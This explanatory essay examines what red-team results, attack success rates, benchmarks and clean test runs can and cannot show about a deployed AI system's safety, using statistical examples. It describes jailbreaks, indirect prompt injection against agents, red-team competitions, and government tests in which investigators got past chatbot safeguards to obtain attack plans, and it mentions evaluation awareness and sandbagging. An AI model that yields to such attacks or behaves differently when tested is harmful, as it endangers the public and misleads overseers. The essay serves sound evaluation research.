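# What each kind of safety evidence can and cannot establish about a deployed AI system

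## Three kinds of claim about a deployed system

Safety evidence for an AI system is the test results and observations that people use to judge how much harm the system is likely to do. Developers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, gather much of this evidence before releasing a model and publish it in a document called a system card. Regulators, customers and outside researchers use the same results to decide how far to trust the system. Anthropic, which develops Claude, relies on such tests to decide whether a model is ready for release and which safeguards should go with it, according to its *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026). Anthropic also acknowledges that "safer than its predecessor" means the new model scored better on a set of tests that somebody built.

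Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, suggests asking two questions of every evaluation: what did the testers actually measure, and what claims does that support? Batalis, who trained as a biochemist, gives the example of a treatment that leaves cells with less of a certain protein. The experimenters measured the amount of protein. Even if the experiment was sound, it doesn't show that the treatment suppresses production of the protein, because the cells might be breaking it down faster.

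People can make the same mistake with AI tests. Someone who cannot name the capital of Laos may still pick Vientiane from a list that also offers London, Paris and Rome. Likewise, a model's high score on a multiple-choice test shows that it can select right answers, but not that it could supply them. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Validating Claims About AI* also treats validity as depending on both the test and the claim someone uses it to support.

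Claims about harm come in three kinds. Suppose a general-purpose assistant, open to the public, handles 10 million requests a day, and the worry is that it might write a fraudulent message in a bank's name that is convincing enough to trick people out of money.

- An existence claim holds that a system can produce a given behaviour at least once under some conditions. "The assistant can write a convincing message in a bank's name."
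- A rate estimate gives the frequency of the behaviour in a stated population of uses. "The assistant writes such a message in 1 of every 100,000 requests from the public." At 10 million requests, that makes 100 messages a day.
- A counterfactual risk claim compares the world with another in which the system is absent or different. "Fraudsters cheat 40 more people a month than they would if the assistant did not exist."

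One saved conversation is enough to prove the existence claim. Establishing the rate requires a count of harmful replies, a count of all replies, and a statement of whose requests the replies answered. The counterfactual claim depends on what the same fraudsters would have done without the assistant, which nobody can observe directly.

Self-driving cars are a more familiar example. A single crash report proves that a certain kind of crash can happen. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) points out that even many crash reports don't establish a crash rate, because a company whose cars drive more miles has more chances to crash. One study the paper discusses covered 7.14 million miles that Waymo's cars drove with no human driver. The mileage made it possible to calculate a crash rate, which the study compared with an estimate of how human drivers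 would have done. That comparison is reliable only to the extent that the roads and driving conditions were similar.

None of the three claims implies the next. A behaviour can exist but be rare. If the assistant writes the fraudulent message once in 10 million requests, it does so about once a day. If it writes the message once in 1,000 requests, it does so 10,000 times a day. Sooner or later a user will post a screenshot in either case, and the screenshot will look the same, so it can't establish how often the behaviour occurs. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a study of how control over AI might fail, makes the general point that showing a system can complete a task is little evidence of when it will attempt the task or how reliably it will succeed.

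A behaviour can also be common and add no harm. If fraudsters can copy equally good messages from a website or get them from another chatbot, then 100 messages a day from the assistant may not increase the number of victims. Testers often don't check for this. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) finds that reports of deliberate attacks on models rarely include a baseline for what a motivated person could do with ordinary web search. Conversely, a very rare reply could add a great deal of harm if it gave a dangerous group the one thing it could not find elsewhere. The assistant might even reduce harm overall, if it talks more people out of paying fraudsters than it helps fraudsters to reach.

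Written as a subtraction, the counterfactual claim is

added harm = harm with the system − harm without it,

and most of the difficulty sits in the second term. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) begins there, estimating the risk in a scenario without language models from historical frequencies and past cases before it estimates what the models add. The usual name for the difference is marginal risk. But "without it" can mean a world with no AI at all, or today's world with every rival chatbot still running, and the choice can settle the answer. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science written for governments, notes that some companies state the risk they will accept as an increase over what existing models or other technologies already pose. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns against using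 other models as the only baseline, since every release then raises the bar for the next. If each of ten releases adds 5 percent to the risk left by the one before, each looks harmless and the total has grown by 63 percent.

### The model and the deployed system

All three claims should usually be about the deployed system rather than the model alone. A model is a trained network that turns input into output. The public uses a deployed system, which consists of the model together with its instructions, filters, tools, account rules and users. The European Union's AI Act makes a similar distinction. A passage in *AI Act Documents* treats models as essential components of AI systems, but says they need further parts, such as a user interface, to become systems. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) explains that the distinction matters legally because such laws try to give model providers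 and system providers different duties.

Filters are the clearest difference. In June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, for general use, had safeguards that block work in high-risk areas of biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5, for a small number of trusted partners, had the relevant safeguards lifted. Anthropic judged from tests of the successor, Mythos 5.1, that the model could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. That finding applies to the model available to vetted users. Separate tests are needed to establish how much help a member of the public can get from Fable 5.1 with its biological safeguards in place.

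Safeguards can also change what outside testers measure without the testers noticing at first. Testers who ran Fable 5 on long computer tasks found that it refused about 35 percent of them and handed them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, partway through. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the switch appeared in a separate log entry and not in the reply. The testers had two sets of results, one for the tasks Fable 5 answered alone and one for the two models together. Which set matters depends on whether the claim is about Fable 5 alone or about the service customers buy, which includes both models.

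A deployed model's behavior also depends on the system prompt, a hidden text that developers usually place before the user's first message. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on the company's own website, where the system prompt includes safety instructions, than through the programming interface with no system prompt. A test through the bare interface would therefore make the website look less safe than it is. It would also be weak evidence about another company's product, whose system prompt might make the model handle harmful requests worse.

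The effect of added software is harder to predict. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) put the same questions to six models directly and through three scaffolds, which are programs that call a model several times and combine the results. Two of the scaffolds barely changed the average safety score. The third, which splits a task among several copies of the model, lowered it by 7.3 percentage points, partly because the splitting often removed the answer options from multiple-choice questions, which changed the test. The averages also hid large changes in opposite directions. On questions about flattering the user, the third scaffold lowered the score of Claude Opus 4.6 by 16.8 points and raised that of Llama 4 by 18.8. No general correction for adding a scaffold would have been right for both models, which is a good reason to test each configuration separately.

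A test before release catches "only a single moment in a system's life" (*Closing the AI Trust Gap*, 2026), and developers change filters, instructions and the model itself after release. Users are also more numerous and more varied than any group of testers. The model may even recognise that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, and behave differently as a result. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found that all six OpenAI models studied made good safety decisions less often in tests than in comparable real use, the opposite of the worry that a model will look safer in tests than it is.

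### Estimand, threat model and distribution

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that a harm rate depends not only on the model but also on how the testers tried to elicit the harm, how they scored the replies, what kind of attacker they assumed and how they sampled the requests. Changing any of these can change the rate even when the model stays the same.

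The estimand is the exact quantity that someone sets out to estimate. Two colleagues might both time "the commute", one from her front door and the other from when the train leaves, and get accurate results that differ by twenty minutes. *What Is Your Estimand?*, an article on research methods, urges authors to define the target precisely before they choose any statistical model. ICH, the body that harmonises drug regulators' rules internationally, warns in its training material that a vague target can lead decision makers to misread a drug's effect.

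People often report AI test scores without specifying what they are estimating. NIST's *New Report* distinguishes a model's accuracy on a test's fixed questions from its accuracy on the wider set of similar questions, and two models can differ clearly on the first without differing clearly on the second. For the imaginary assistant, "how often does it help fraudsters?" might mean the share of replies that help, or the share of users who ever get such a reply. These are different measures, because a hundred harmful replies a day could go to a hundred curious people or to one criminal using a script.

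A threat model specifies who might cause harm, by what route and with what resources. A front-door lock that resists a stranger for five minutes is a fair defence against a passing thief but none against a former tenant who kept a key. In the fraud example, a teenager who tries one request and gives up is a different threat from an organised gang with many accounts and access to rival chatbots. The gang will probably extract more messages from the assistant, but it may need them less because it can use the other chatbots. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems, so a published rate can lack a stated attacker.

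A distribution here is the mix of requests a system receives. The test distribution is the mix the testers chose, and the deployment distribution is the mix that comes from the public. Batalis remarks that most people know somebody who passed a driving exam and drives badly. The exam covers half an hour of driving with an examiner watching, but drivers later face ice, darkness and distracting passengers.

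The rate of harmful messages can depend heavily on the mix of requests. Suppose the assistant receives 10 million requests a day, of which 1 in 10,000 is a deliberate attempt at fraud, and 2 percent of those attempts succeed. Suppose it also produces the harmful message by accident in 1 of every million ordinary requests. The 1,000 deliberate attempts then yield 20 harmful messages a day, and the ordinary requests yield about 10 more, for a total of about 30, or 3 per million requests. A test made up entirely of deliberate attempts would measure a rate of 2 percent, and applying that rate to all traffic would predict 200,000 harmful messages a day. If the number of deliberate attempts doubles, the daily total rises to about 50 even though the assistant hasn't changed.

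Releasing a model can also change the deployment mix. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) examines users who adjust their requests to what a model can do. A difference between an old and a new model in live use may then come from the models, the requests or both. Suppose an old model succeeds on 95 percent of easy tasks and 50 percent of hard ones, and a new model succeeds on 96 and 60 percent. If 10 percent of the tasks users gave the old model were hard, it succeeded 90.5 percent of the time. If users trust the new model more and 40 percent of the tasks they give it are hard, it succeeds 81.6 percent of the time, even though it is better at both kinds of task.

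### The main kinds of evidence

Release decisions rely mainly on four kinds of evidence. All four use stand-ins for harm, because testing cannot involve causing the harm itself. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, observes in a guide to safety evaluations that nobody tests for biological risk by carrying out an attack.

In **red teaming**, people or programs try to make a system behave harmfully and record the results. They often report an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that a human or automated judge counts as successful.

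A static benchmark is a fixed set of questions or prompts with a fixed scoring rule, so testers can use it to compare different models or successive versions of one model.

**Classifier accuracy reports.** A safeguard classifier flags requests or replies as dangerous so that the system can block them or pass them to a reviewer. Its accuracy report gives a miss rate (the share of dangerous items it fails to flag) and a false alarm rate (the share of harmless items it flags).

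In an **uplift trial**, researchers have some people attempt a task with an AI system and others attempt it without, then compare the two groups' results. The group without the system provides the baseline that a counterfactual claim needs, at least for the task and participants in the trial.

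## Red-team findings and attack success rates

A red-team exercise starts from a list of things the system should not do. For the imaginary public assistant, the list might include writing a message in a bank's name that asks customers for their passwords. The organisers decide who will attack, what the attackers can see and how long they have. The attackers then reword, split up or disguise the forbidden request until the assistant complies or they give up. A judge decides which replies count as successes. A request that gets past a model's safeguards is called a jailbreak. Some systems are agents, which can also take actions such as sending email or making payments. Attackers can hide instructions for an agent in a web page or document that it will read, which is called indirect prompt injection.

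The exercise produces a set of saved failures. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes this use of red teaming as a type of "existence proof", because it finds examples of bad behaviour without trying to count them. One genuine example refutes the claim that the assistant never writes such messages, however often it refused before. This holds even if the attackers are experts and their wording looks nothing like ordinary traffic.

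### What the proof requires

A saved reply might reflect a mistake in the records, such as a test run on the wrong version of the model. Reproducing the failure makes that much less likely. But a language model's output is partly random, so a prompt that works once may get a refusal the next time. *The Great Pretender* (2026) proposes counting a jailbreak as a success only if every one of a set number of repeated evaluations finds a harmful reply. That standard is suitable for testing whether an attack is reliable, but it is too strict for showing that an attack can work at all, since a prompt that works only once in ten tries can still produce a harmful reply. To show that, a second success under the recorded settings is enough, preferably by somebody else.

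A reliable attack success rate also requires a sound method of judging replies. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight kinds of attack on three small open models, using 50 harmful requests. One judging method searched for phrases of refusal and counted any reply without them as a success. By that method, attacks that translated the requests into less common languages succeeded in 144 of 150 cases. Another method, which used a language model to check how specific and convincing each reply was, counted 4 successes in 150. When the researchers read 50 of the replies from one model, they found that 31 only translated the request back into English, and the phrase search would have counted those as successful attacks.

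A red-team finding supports a claim about the deployed system only if the attackers broke that system, not just the model on its own, and the output was actually harmful. A reply can be confident, detailed and menacing but get a crucial step wrong, and a judge without specialist knowledge may not notice.

In November 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, released the results of covert tests that meet many of these conditions. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* describes how investigators got information for planning attacks from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026. Two of the chatbots helped plan a bombing, and the other two helped plan an attack on the electrical grid. The investigators were testing deployed systems, since their prompts triggered safeguards on all four platforms, including refusals and account suspensions. They got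 around these safeguards with common techniques. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that they also checked the output through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, including a bomb squad commander.

The evidence that these results can be reproduced is weaker, because the investigators ran the experiment once on each platform. The four separate failures are good evidence that public chatbots could do this, but weaker evidence about any one of them. The check on harm was also limited. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Washington just caught 4 AI chatbots planning terror attacks*, reports that GAO called a plan viable if a person "would likely be able to carry out the actions", but did not test every step. One chatbot drew a map with roads in the wrong places. OpenAI and Google both said that the investigators had used older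 models, which limits the finding to the systems as they were in the spring.

### Lower bounds on capability

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that existence proofs also set a lower bound on a system's capabilities, because completing a task conclusively establishes that the system can do it. Further testing can raise that bound but not lower it. Developers therefore have to guard at least against what testers have demonstrated, without knowing how much further they need to go.

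On the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5 percent of a certain class of software flaws. When another team gave the same model better supporting software, it exploited 71 percent on the first attempt and all of them when it had several attempts. The 5 percent figure was a correct lower bound on the model's ability but would have been a badly wrong estimate of it.

One success is good evidence that a model can do a task, but it establishes little if the model could have succeeded by luck. Random guessing, for example, gets about a quarter of four-option questions right. Luck rarely explains a long piece of working code.

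The test task may also poorly represent the real-world task. Barnett and Thiergart acknowledge this, but they mostly worry that the model will do better in the world than in the test. It could also do worse, because a test may leave out obstacles that stop most real attempts, such as a bank's own fraud checks. Success then sets a lower bound on how well the model can perform in the test, but not on how much harm it would cause outside it.

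The lower bound also applies only to the configuration that the testers used. A developer can remove an ability from a deployed system overnight by adding a filter, even though the model keeps that ability while its weights (the numbers it learned in training) are unchanged. All four companies told GAO that they had improved their models and safeguards since the tests. If they are right, the same prompts might fail today, but the spring result would still be true of the systems as they were then. A failed attack doesn't show as simply that a system is secure, because the attackers may have missed something.

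### Frequency, severity and the alternative

Anthropic told GAO that it does not dispute that "a determined tester can get harmful content" from its system, so the investigators and at least one of the companies agree that this is possible. The disagreement that matters for policy is about how often it happens and what difference it makes.

GAO's trained investigators succeeded on all four platforms they tested, an attack success rate of 100 percent, by persisting through refusals for up to 12 hours. That rate doesn't measure how often ordinary requests, or even malicious ones, would get a usable plan. Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's work on information technology and cybersecurity, said that the testing was not "a statistically significant sample". The testing also can't be used to rank the chatbots, because each one faced a single scenario and GAO has not disclosed which produced which plan.

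Most red-team exercises score each attack only as a success or a failure, which also leaves out severity. An attack that makes an agent reveal a stranger's appointment gets the same score as one that makes it empty a company's bank account. GAO went further by asking experts about viability, but a viable plan becomes an attack only if someone wants to carry it out, obtains the materials, and avoids mistakes and the police.

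GAO acknowledged that the information "wasn't new" but said the danger was speed, because the chatbots combined it into plans within hours, when the same work would otherwise take weeks or months. That may well be true, and it would matter, since a person who would have lost interest after a week might not lose interest in an afternoon. But the covert tests timed only the work done with a chatbot, so measuring the time saved would require an uplift trial.

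Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested the report, said that unless Congress acts it is "a question of when—not if" somebody uses AI to plan and carry out a major attack. Four successful tests don't establish that claim, though one can believe it on other grounds. Whether it is true depends on how many people try, how often they succeed and what they would have done without AI.

### The agent challenge of 2025

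A much larger exercise shows how quickly the existence of a successful attack stops distinguishing one system from another. In March and April 2025, Gray Swan, a company that runs red-team competitions, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, invited the public to attack 22 models. The organisers wrote 44 scenarios in which a model acted as an agent with simulated tools, such as a medical clerk with access to patients' records. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by trying to make the agents break their rules, without knowing which model they were attacking. Automated judges ruled first, and government experts could settle appeals.

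*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports about 1.8 million attempted attacks, of which more than 62,000 succeeded. Every model failed repeatedly on every target behaviour.

These results are strong evidence that attacks can succeed against all 22 models, at least when the models act as agents in simulated settings. They can't be used to rank the models, because all 22 have the same score. A single successful attack counts as a failure, regardless of how many attempts were made. If the competitors had spread their attempts evenly, each model would have faced about 1,860 in each scenario. If each attempt were independent and had a 0.5 percent chance of succeeding against one model and a 5 percent chance against another, the first model would have a 99.99 percent chance of failing at least once in 1,860 attempts, and the second would be all but certain to fail. The two would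 therefore almost certainly get the same score, despite a tenfold difference in how often attacks succeed.

The organisers saw differences between the models when they allowed fewer attempts. They picked 4,700 of the best attacks and replayed them against 19 models, some of which had not been in the competition. The models failed on 20 to 60 percent of behaviours when each was tested with a single attack, and most failed on close to 100 percent with ten.

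The share of user sessions in which an attack succeeded varied by model and was lowest for Anthropic's Claude models. Across the challenge, it averaged 5.7 percent for direct requests and 27.1 percent for indirect prompt injections. OpenAI's o3 joined late, after competitors had had time to learn what worked, and the organisers warn that this may have inflated its rate.

A follow-up competition focused on indirect prompt injection and required the agent to hide its actions from the user. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that all 13 models failed again, but at rates from 0.5 percent of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gray Swan has continued to repeat the competition, most recently in August 2026 according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (Reflection, 2026).

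Differences in who attacked each model probably don't explain a seventeenfold gap, since most models faced between 130 and 160 different people. The comparison is still imperfect, because a few skilled competitors produced a large share of the successes and everyone could choose where to spend their effort. The organisers also switched off step-by-step reasoning in most of the models, including Claude Opus 4.5, but not in Gemini 2.5 Pro. A customer who uses Opus with reasoning on is using a configuration the competition did not test.

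The rates also don't predict how often real attacks will succeed. The competitors could read the whole conversation before writing their hidden instructions, which a real attacker usually couldn't do. But an attacker with less information and more skill, or more money to gain, might do better than the competitors, so it seems too strong to call the results an upper bound on vulnerability within a single turn, as Dziemian and colleagues do.

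### What an attack success rate estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues, all at Microsoft, set out the conditions for comparing two success rates. Their main point is that the rates are estimates, and that people want to compare the quantities being estimated. Those quantities depend on four choices, which the bank-message example can illustrate.

- The success criteria define which replies count as harmful. A message with a bank's name and a request for passwords might count, and a general description of how such messages work might not.
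- The distribution of goals is the mix of harmful requests that the tester cares about. A goal is what the attacker wants, such as a message in a bank's name, and an attacker can pursue one goal with many different wordings.
- The conditions cover the attackers' resources, information and limits, including whether they developed their attacks on this system or borrowed them from another.
- The aggregation is the rule for turning the results of many attempts into one result. A tester might try each goal once, or try it 50 times and count it as achieved if any attempt works.

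The first three make up what they call a probabilistic threat model. This model and the aggregation rule together define the estimand, which is the probability that an attack succeeds by the tester's definition of success.

Aggregation causes the most confusion, partly because the term "attack success rate" is misleading. In most jailbreak research, it means the share of goals that attackers achieved, not the share of attacks that worked. The follow-up competition used attempts, but the rate still depends on which attempts are counted. Competitors made 271,588 attempts, looked at the replies, and submitted 67,634 of them for judging. The 8,648 successes are 3.2 percent of the attempts and 12.8 percent of the submissions.

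One of the two requirements for comparing rates is conceptual coherence, which means that the quantities they estimate are worth comparing. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of a drug trial in which 65 percent of patients on a new treatment survive for two years and 40 percent on the old one survive for three. These figures don't show that the new treatment is better. A published comparison of two jailbreaking methods made a similar mistake. The study reported success rates of 89 percent for its own method, which had 392 replies to choose from for each harmful request, and 31 percent for a rival, which had one. A request that works only 1 percent of the time has a 98 percent chance of working at least once in 392 independent tries.

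The other requirement is measurement validity, which means that the test measures the estimand the tester has defined. A test can fail this requirement because its prompts aren't clearly harmful. A widely used set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts includes ten on political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues compared these ten with the OpenAI policy they were meant to violate, and found that answering one would clearly break the policy, seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. Several only asked whether a model could help with something, without asking it to help. A high success rate on prompts like these is poor evidence that a model is dangerous.

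A judge's errors can also favour one system over another. Suppose attacks truly succeed half the time against both system A and system B. On A's replies, the judge labels 76 percent of the real successes and 16 percent of the failures as successes, which gives a measured rate of 46 percent. On B's replies, it labels 90 percent of the real successes and 30 percent of the failures as successes, which gives 60 percent. The judge is right 80 percent of the time on each system, but B looks considerably less safe. Testers can correct for such errors if they measure them separately for each system, but Chouldechova and colleagues found that jailbreak studies rarely do.

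The choice of judge can change which of two models appears more vulnerable to an attack. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which one attack succeeded 24 percent of the time against Claude Haiku and 40 percent against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to a judge that followed fixed rules. With ChatGPT as the judge, the rates were 64 percent for Haiku and 36 percent for Sonnet.

### Repeated attempts

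To see how much aggregation matters, Chouldechova and colleagues tested two Llama 2 chat models, which are old and small by current standards. They collected 49 replies to each of 100 harmful prompts under each of 49 combinations of the settings that control how a model chooses its words. The most important setting is temperature, which makes the choice of words more random as it rises.

For the larger model, the chance that a single reply was harmful stayed at about 20 percent under nearly all the settings, but the share of prompts with at least one harmful reply out of 49 rose steeply with temperature. An earlier study had concluded that some settings make models more vulnerable. On these results, most of that effect came from combining random settings with many tries.

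The average success rate per try can stay the same while the share of prompts that succeed at least once rises. Suppose a tester tries two prompts 49 times each. At low temperature, one succeeds on 40 percent of tries and the other never does, so the average is 20 percent and the share that succeeds at least once is 50 percent. At a higher temperature, the rates become 37 and 3 percent. The average is still 20 percent, and the first prompt is still almost certain to succeed at least once, but the second now has a 78 percent chance of doing so, which raises the expected share to 89 percent.

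They also sent the smaller model harmful requests with no jailbreak, 50 times each at a high temperature. They got at least one harmful reply to 83 percent of the requests. In an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreaking methods on the same model, the best scored 88 percent and most of the others scored below 60. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are only roughly comparable. Still, anyone who claims that a jailbreak works should first show that it beats sending the plain request 50 times.

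The arithmetic of repeated attempts is simple if the attempts are independent. If each one succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*.

If every prompt has the same 2 percent success rate per attempt, about 87 percent of prompts will have succeeded at least once after 100 attempts each. The average rate is also 2 percent if half the prompts succeed 4 percent of the time and the other half never succeed. In that case, about 98 percent of the vulnerable half will have succeeded after 100 attempts each, which is only about 49 percent of all prompts.

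| Attempts on each prompt | Every prompt at 2% | Half at 4%, half at zero |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 18% | 17% |
| 100 | 87% | 49% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 50% |

An average attack success rate of 2% could mean that every prompt works 2% of the time, or that half the prompts work 4% of the time and the other half never work. A tester who sends 1,000 prompts once each will see about 20 successes in either case, so cannot tell them apart. Sending each prompt 100 times would distinguish them, because about 870 prompts would succeed at least once in the first case and about 490 in the second. If every prompt works occasionally, limiting how often one account can try will help a great deal. If half the prompts never work, it makes more sense for the developer to find out why the other half do.

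Real prompts seldom fall into such distinct groups. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) models the unknown success probability with a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 that testers can update after seeing *k* successes in *n* attempts. If the distribution has a mean of 2 percent and puts many prompts close to zero (parameters 0.5 and 24.5), about 56 percent of prompts succeed within 100 attempts. The 2 percent average alone is consistent with all of these cases.

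The formula also makes the strong assumption that attempts are independent. A person who gets a refusal will usually change the wording and may learn from the failure, which makes later attempts more likely to work. A deployed system may suspend the account after the fifth attempt, preventing any more. The formula describes a program that sends the same text repeatedly, which is a real threat but not the only one.

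Repeating a prompt also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless replies, and its errors are independent, a prompt with 100 harmless replies has a 63 percent chance of being counted as a success. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests, in their original wording, to a Llama 2 model 100 times each. The same requests had produced no successes in their main test. After 100 tries, the phrase search counted every request as a success and the stricter judge counted half, though some of the replies were incoherent or unrelated to the request. Even the stricter count gives strong reason not to rely on a single refusal.

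Counting a goal as achieved after one success in 100 attempts may exaggerate the danger if the attacker has to recognize which reply succeeded. If a chatbot gives 99 wrong answers to a technical question and one right one, an attacker who doesn't already know the subject may be unable to tell which is right. The count is reasonable when the harm happens whether or not the attacker notices, as when an agent makes a fraudulent payment on the 60th attempt.

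### Tracking one system under a fixed protocol

Someone who runs these tests might reply that most of this is irrelevant, because a developer often wants to know only whether this month's version of its model is harder to break than last month's, not how the model compares with a competitor's or how much crime to expect. If the developer keeps the goals, wording, settings, judge and number of attempts the same, it is estimating the same thing both times. A fall in the success rate from 8 percent to 3 percent is then evidence that the new version is harder to break, even if neither rate describes what happens outside the test.

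Repeating the same attack procedure on each version of a system meets the requirement of conceptual coherence, but it doesn't guarantee measurement validity. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the comparison can still be invalid, for example if the development team has trained the new version on the test questions. A model can learn to refuse the particular attacks in a fixed set while remaining open to slight variations on them. The judge may also make different mistakes on the new version, for example because the new version's refusals are longer or more polite. And attackers don't keep to a fixed protocol. Dziemian and colleagues note that newer attacks, adapted to the defence, have easily beaten defences whose reported attack success rate was zero.

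For these reasons, a rise in the attack success rate is usually more informative than a fall. If old attacks start working again, training on the test can't be the explanation, and if the judge's decisions prove correct when checked, the developer has probably broken something. If old attacks stop working, the model may have become more robust, or it may only have learned to resist those particular attacks. To help distinguish the two, a developer can keep some attacks out of training, have people check a sample of the judge's decisions for each version of the model, and give a fresh group of attackers the same amount of time with both versions.

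## What a test shows when it finds nothing

A test result is clean when nobody observed any harmful behaviour. In the summary of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic writes that it has "not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak" for Fable 5.1, and that its monitoring found no sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. These statements are more reassuring the more likely the search was to find a problem if there was one.

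The simplest case is a tester who sends the assistant *n* requests and gets no harmful replies. If each request has the same probability *p* of a harmful reply, and the results are independent, the chance of a clean result is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest plausible harm rate, statisticians usually look for the rate that would give a clean result only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

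Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained this "rule of three" to doctors in 1983. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons for groups of more than 30 patients. If none of a surgeon's last 100 patients had a certain complication, the rule implies that its rate could still be as high as about 3 percent.

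Kaur applies the rule to AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests. If a model gives no harmful replies to them, the 95 percent upper bound on its rate of harmful replies is 0.57 percent, or about 1 in 174. If all 10 million of the imaginary assistant's daily requests resembled the test, a rate at that bound would mean about 57,000 harmful replies a day. The true number might be far lower, even zero. The rule is pessimistic by design, and *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that the pessimism compounds when people combine several such estimates.

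If the true rate were above the bound of 0.57 percent, a clean result would happen less than 5 percent of the time. This is not the same as a 95 percent chance that the true rate is below the bound.

Reporting the bound takes one extra line. *BioFirewall* (2026) describes a program that screens plans for genetic engineering. The program refused none of 288 legitimate research plans, and the published record gives an upper bound of 1.03 percent on the rate of wrongful refusals, with a note that this assumes the plans are independent.

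### How far a clean result should change a belief

How much a clean result should raise confidence in a model depends on how much more often safe models get clean results than dangerous ones do. Similarly, a friend not answering the phone is good evidence that she is out only if she usually answers when she is home.

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the test result if the model is dangerous, divided by the probability of the same result if the model is acceptable. Multiplying the pre-test odds that the model is dangerous by this ratio gives the post-test odds. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio near zero is strong evidence of safety.

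Kaur compares a dangerous harm rate with an acceptable rate half as high, because a 50 percent reduction is the improvement that safety reports most often claim. Suppose the dangerous rate is 1 in 1,000 and the acceptable rate is 1 in 2,000. A test of 520 prompts would find no harm in a dangerous model 59 percent of the time and in an acceptable one 77 percent of the time. The ratio of the first probability to the second is 0.77, so someone who initially thought the two equally likely should lower the probability that the model is dangerous from 50 percent to about 44 percent.

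If the dangerous rate is 1 in 100, the same test is much more informative. A dangerous model gets a clean result 0.5 percent of the time, and an acceptable one 7.4 percent of the time. The ratio of these probabilities is about 0.07, so a clean result lowers the probability of danger from 50 percent to about 7 percent.

These results depend on which two rates the tester compares. In the first case, if "acceptable" meant a rate of zero instead of half the dangerous rate, the ratio would fall from 0.77 to 0.59. In the second case, a clean result is unlikely at either rate, so a tester who gets one should suspect that the true rate is lower than both.

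A tester who weighs every possible rate instead of just two still has to decide how plausible each rate was before the test. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that different starting assumptions, all meant to be neutral, can give conflicting advice. After 520 prompts with no harmful replies, two standard assumptions of this kind give average estimates of about 1 in 520 and 1 in 1,040. For the assistant, those rates would mean about 19,000 and 9,600 harmful replies a day.

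Kaur also asks when a clean result is stronger evidence than a single harmful reply in the same number of prompts. Kaur measures evidence in bits, where one bit doubles or halves the odds that the system is dangerous. If the dangerous rate of harmful replies is 1 in 1,000 and the acceptable rate is half that, a clean result on 520 prompts provides 0.375 bits of evidence for safety, and one harmful reply provides 0.625 bits of evidence for danger. With the acceptable rate still at half the dangerous one, the two results are equally strong evidence when the dangerous rate is about 0.69/*n*, where *n* is the number of prompts. Kaur calls this the crossing rate, and for 520 prompts it is about 1 in 750. The clean result is stronger evidence when the dangerous rate is higher than the crossing rate.

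A failure that testers can reproduce proves that the model is capable of it, whatever the failure rate, and a good record does not cancel that out. But one harmful reply in 520 prompts can, like a clean run, be evidence for the safer hypothesis. If the dangerous rate is 1 in 100, a dangerous model would produce about five harmful replies and an acceptable one two or three. A clean run and a run with one harmful reply support opposite hypotheses, with the clean run being the stronger evidence, only when the dangerous rate is between about 1 in 750 and 1 in 375.

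### How many prompts are enough

Testers can use the same formulas to calculate how many prompts they need before they start. Kaur calculated this number for four possible harm rates. For each rate, the first row of the table gives the number of prompts at which a model with that rate would have less than a 5 percent chance of a clean result. The other rows give the number of clean prompts that would reduce the odds of that rate, compared with half that rate, by a chosen factor.

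| Purpose of the test | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean result less than 5% likely | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Odds of danger halved | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Odds of danger cut tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Odds of danger cut a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

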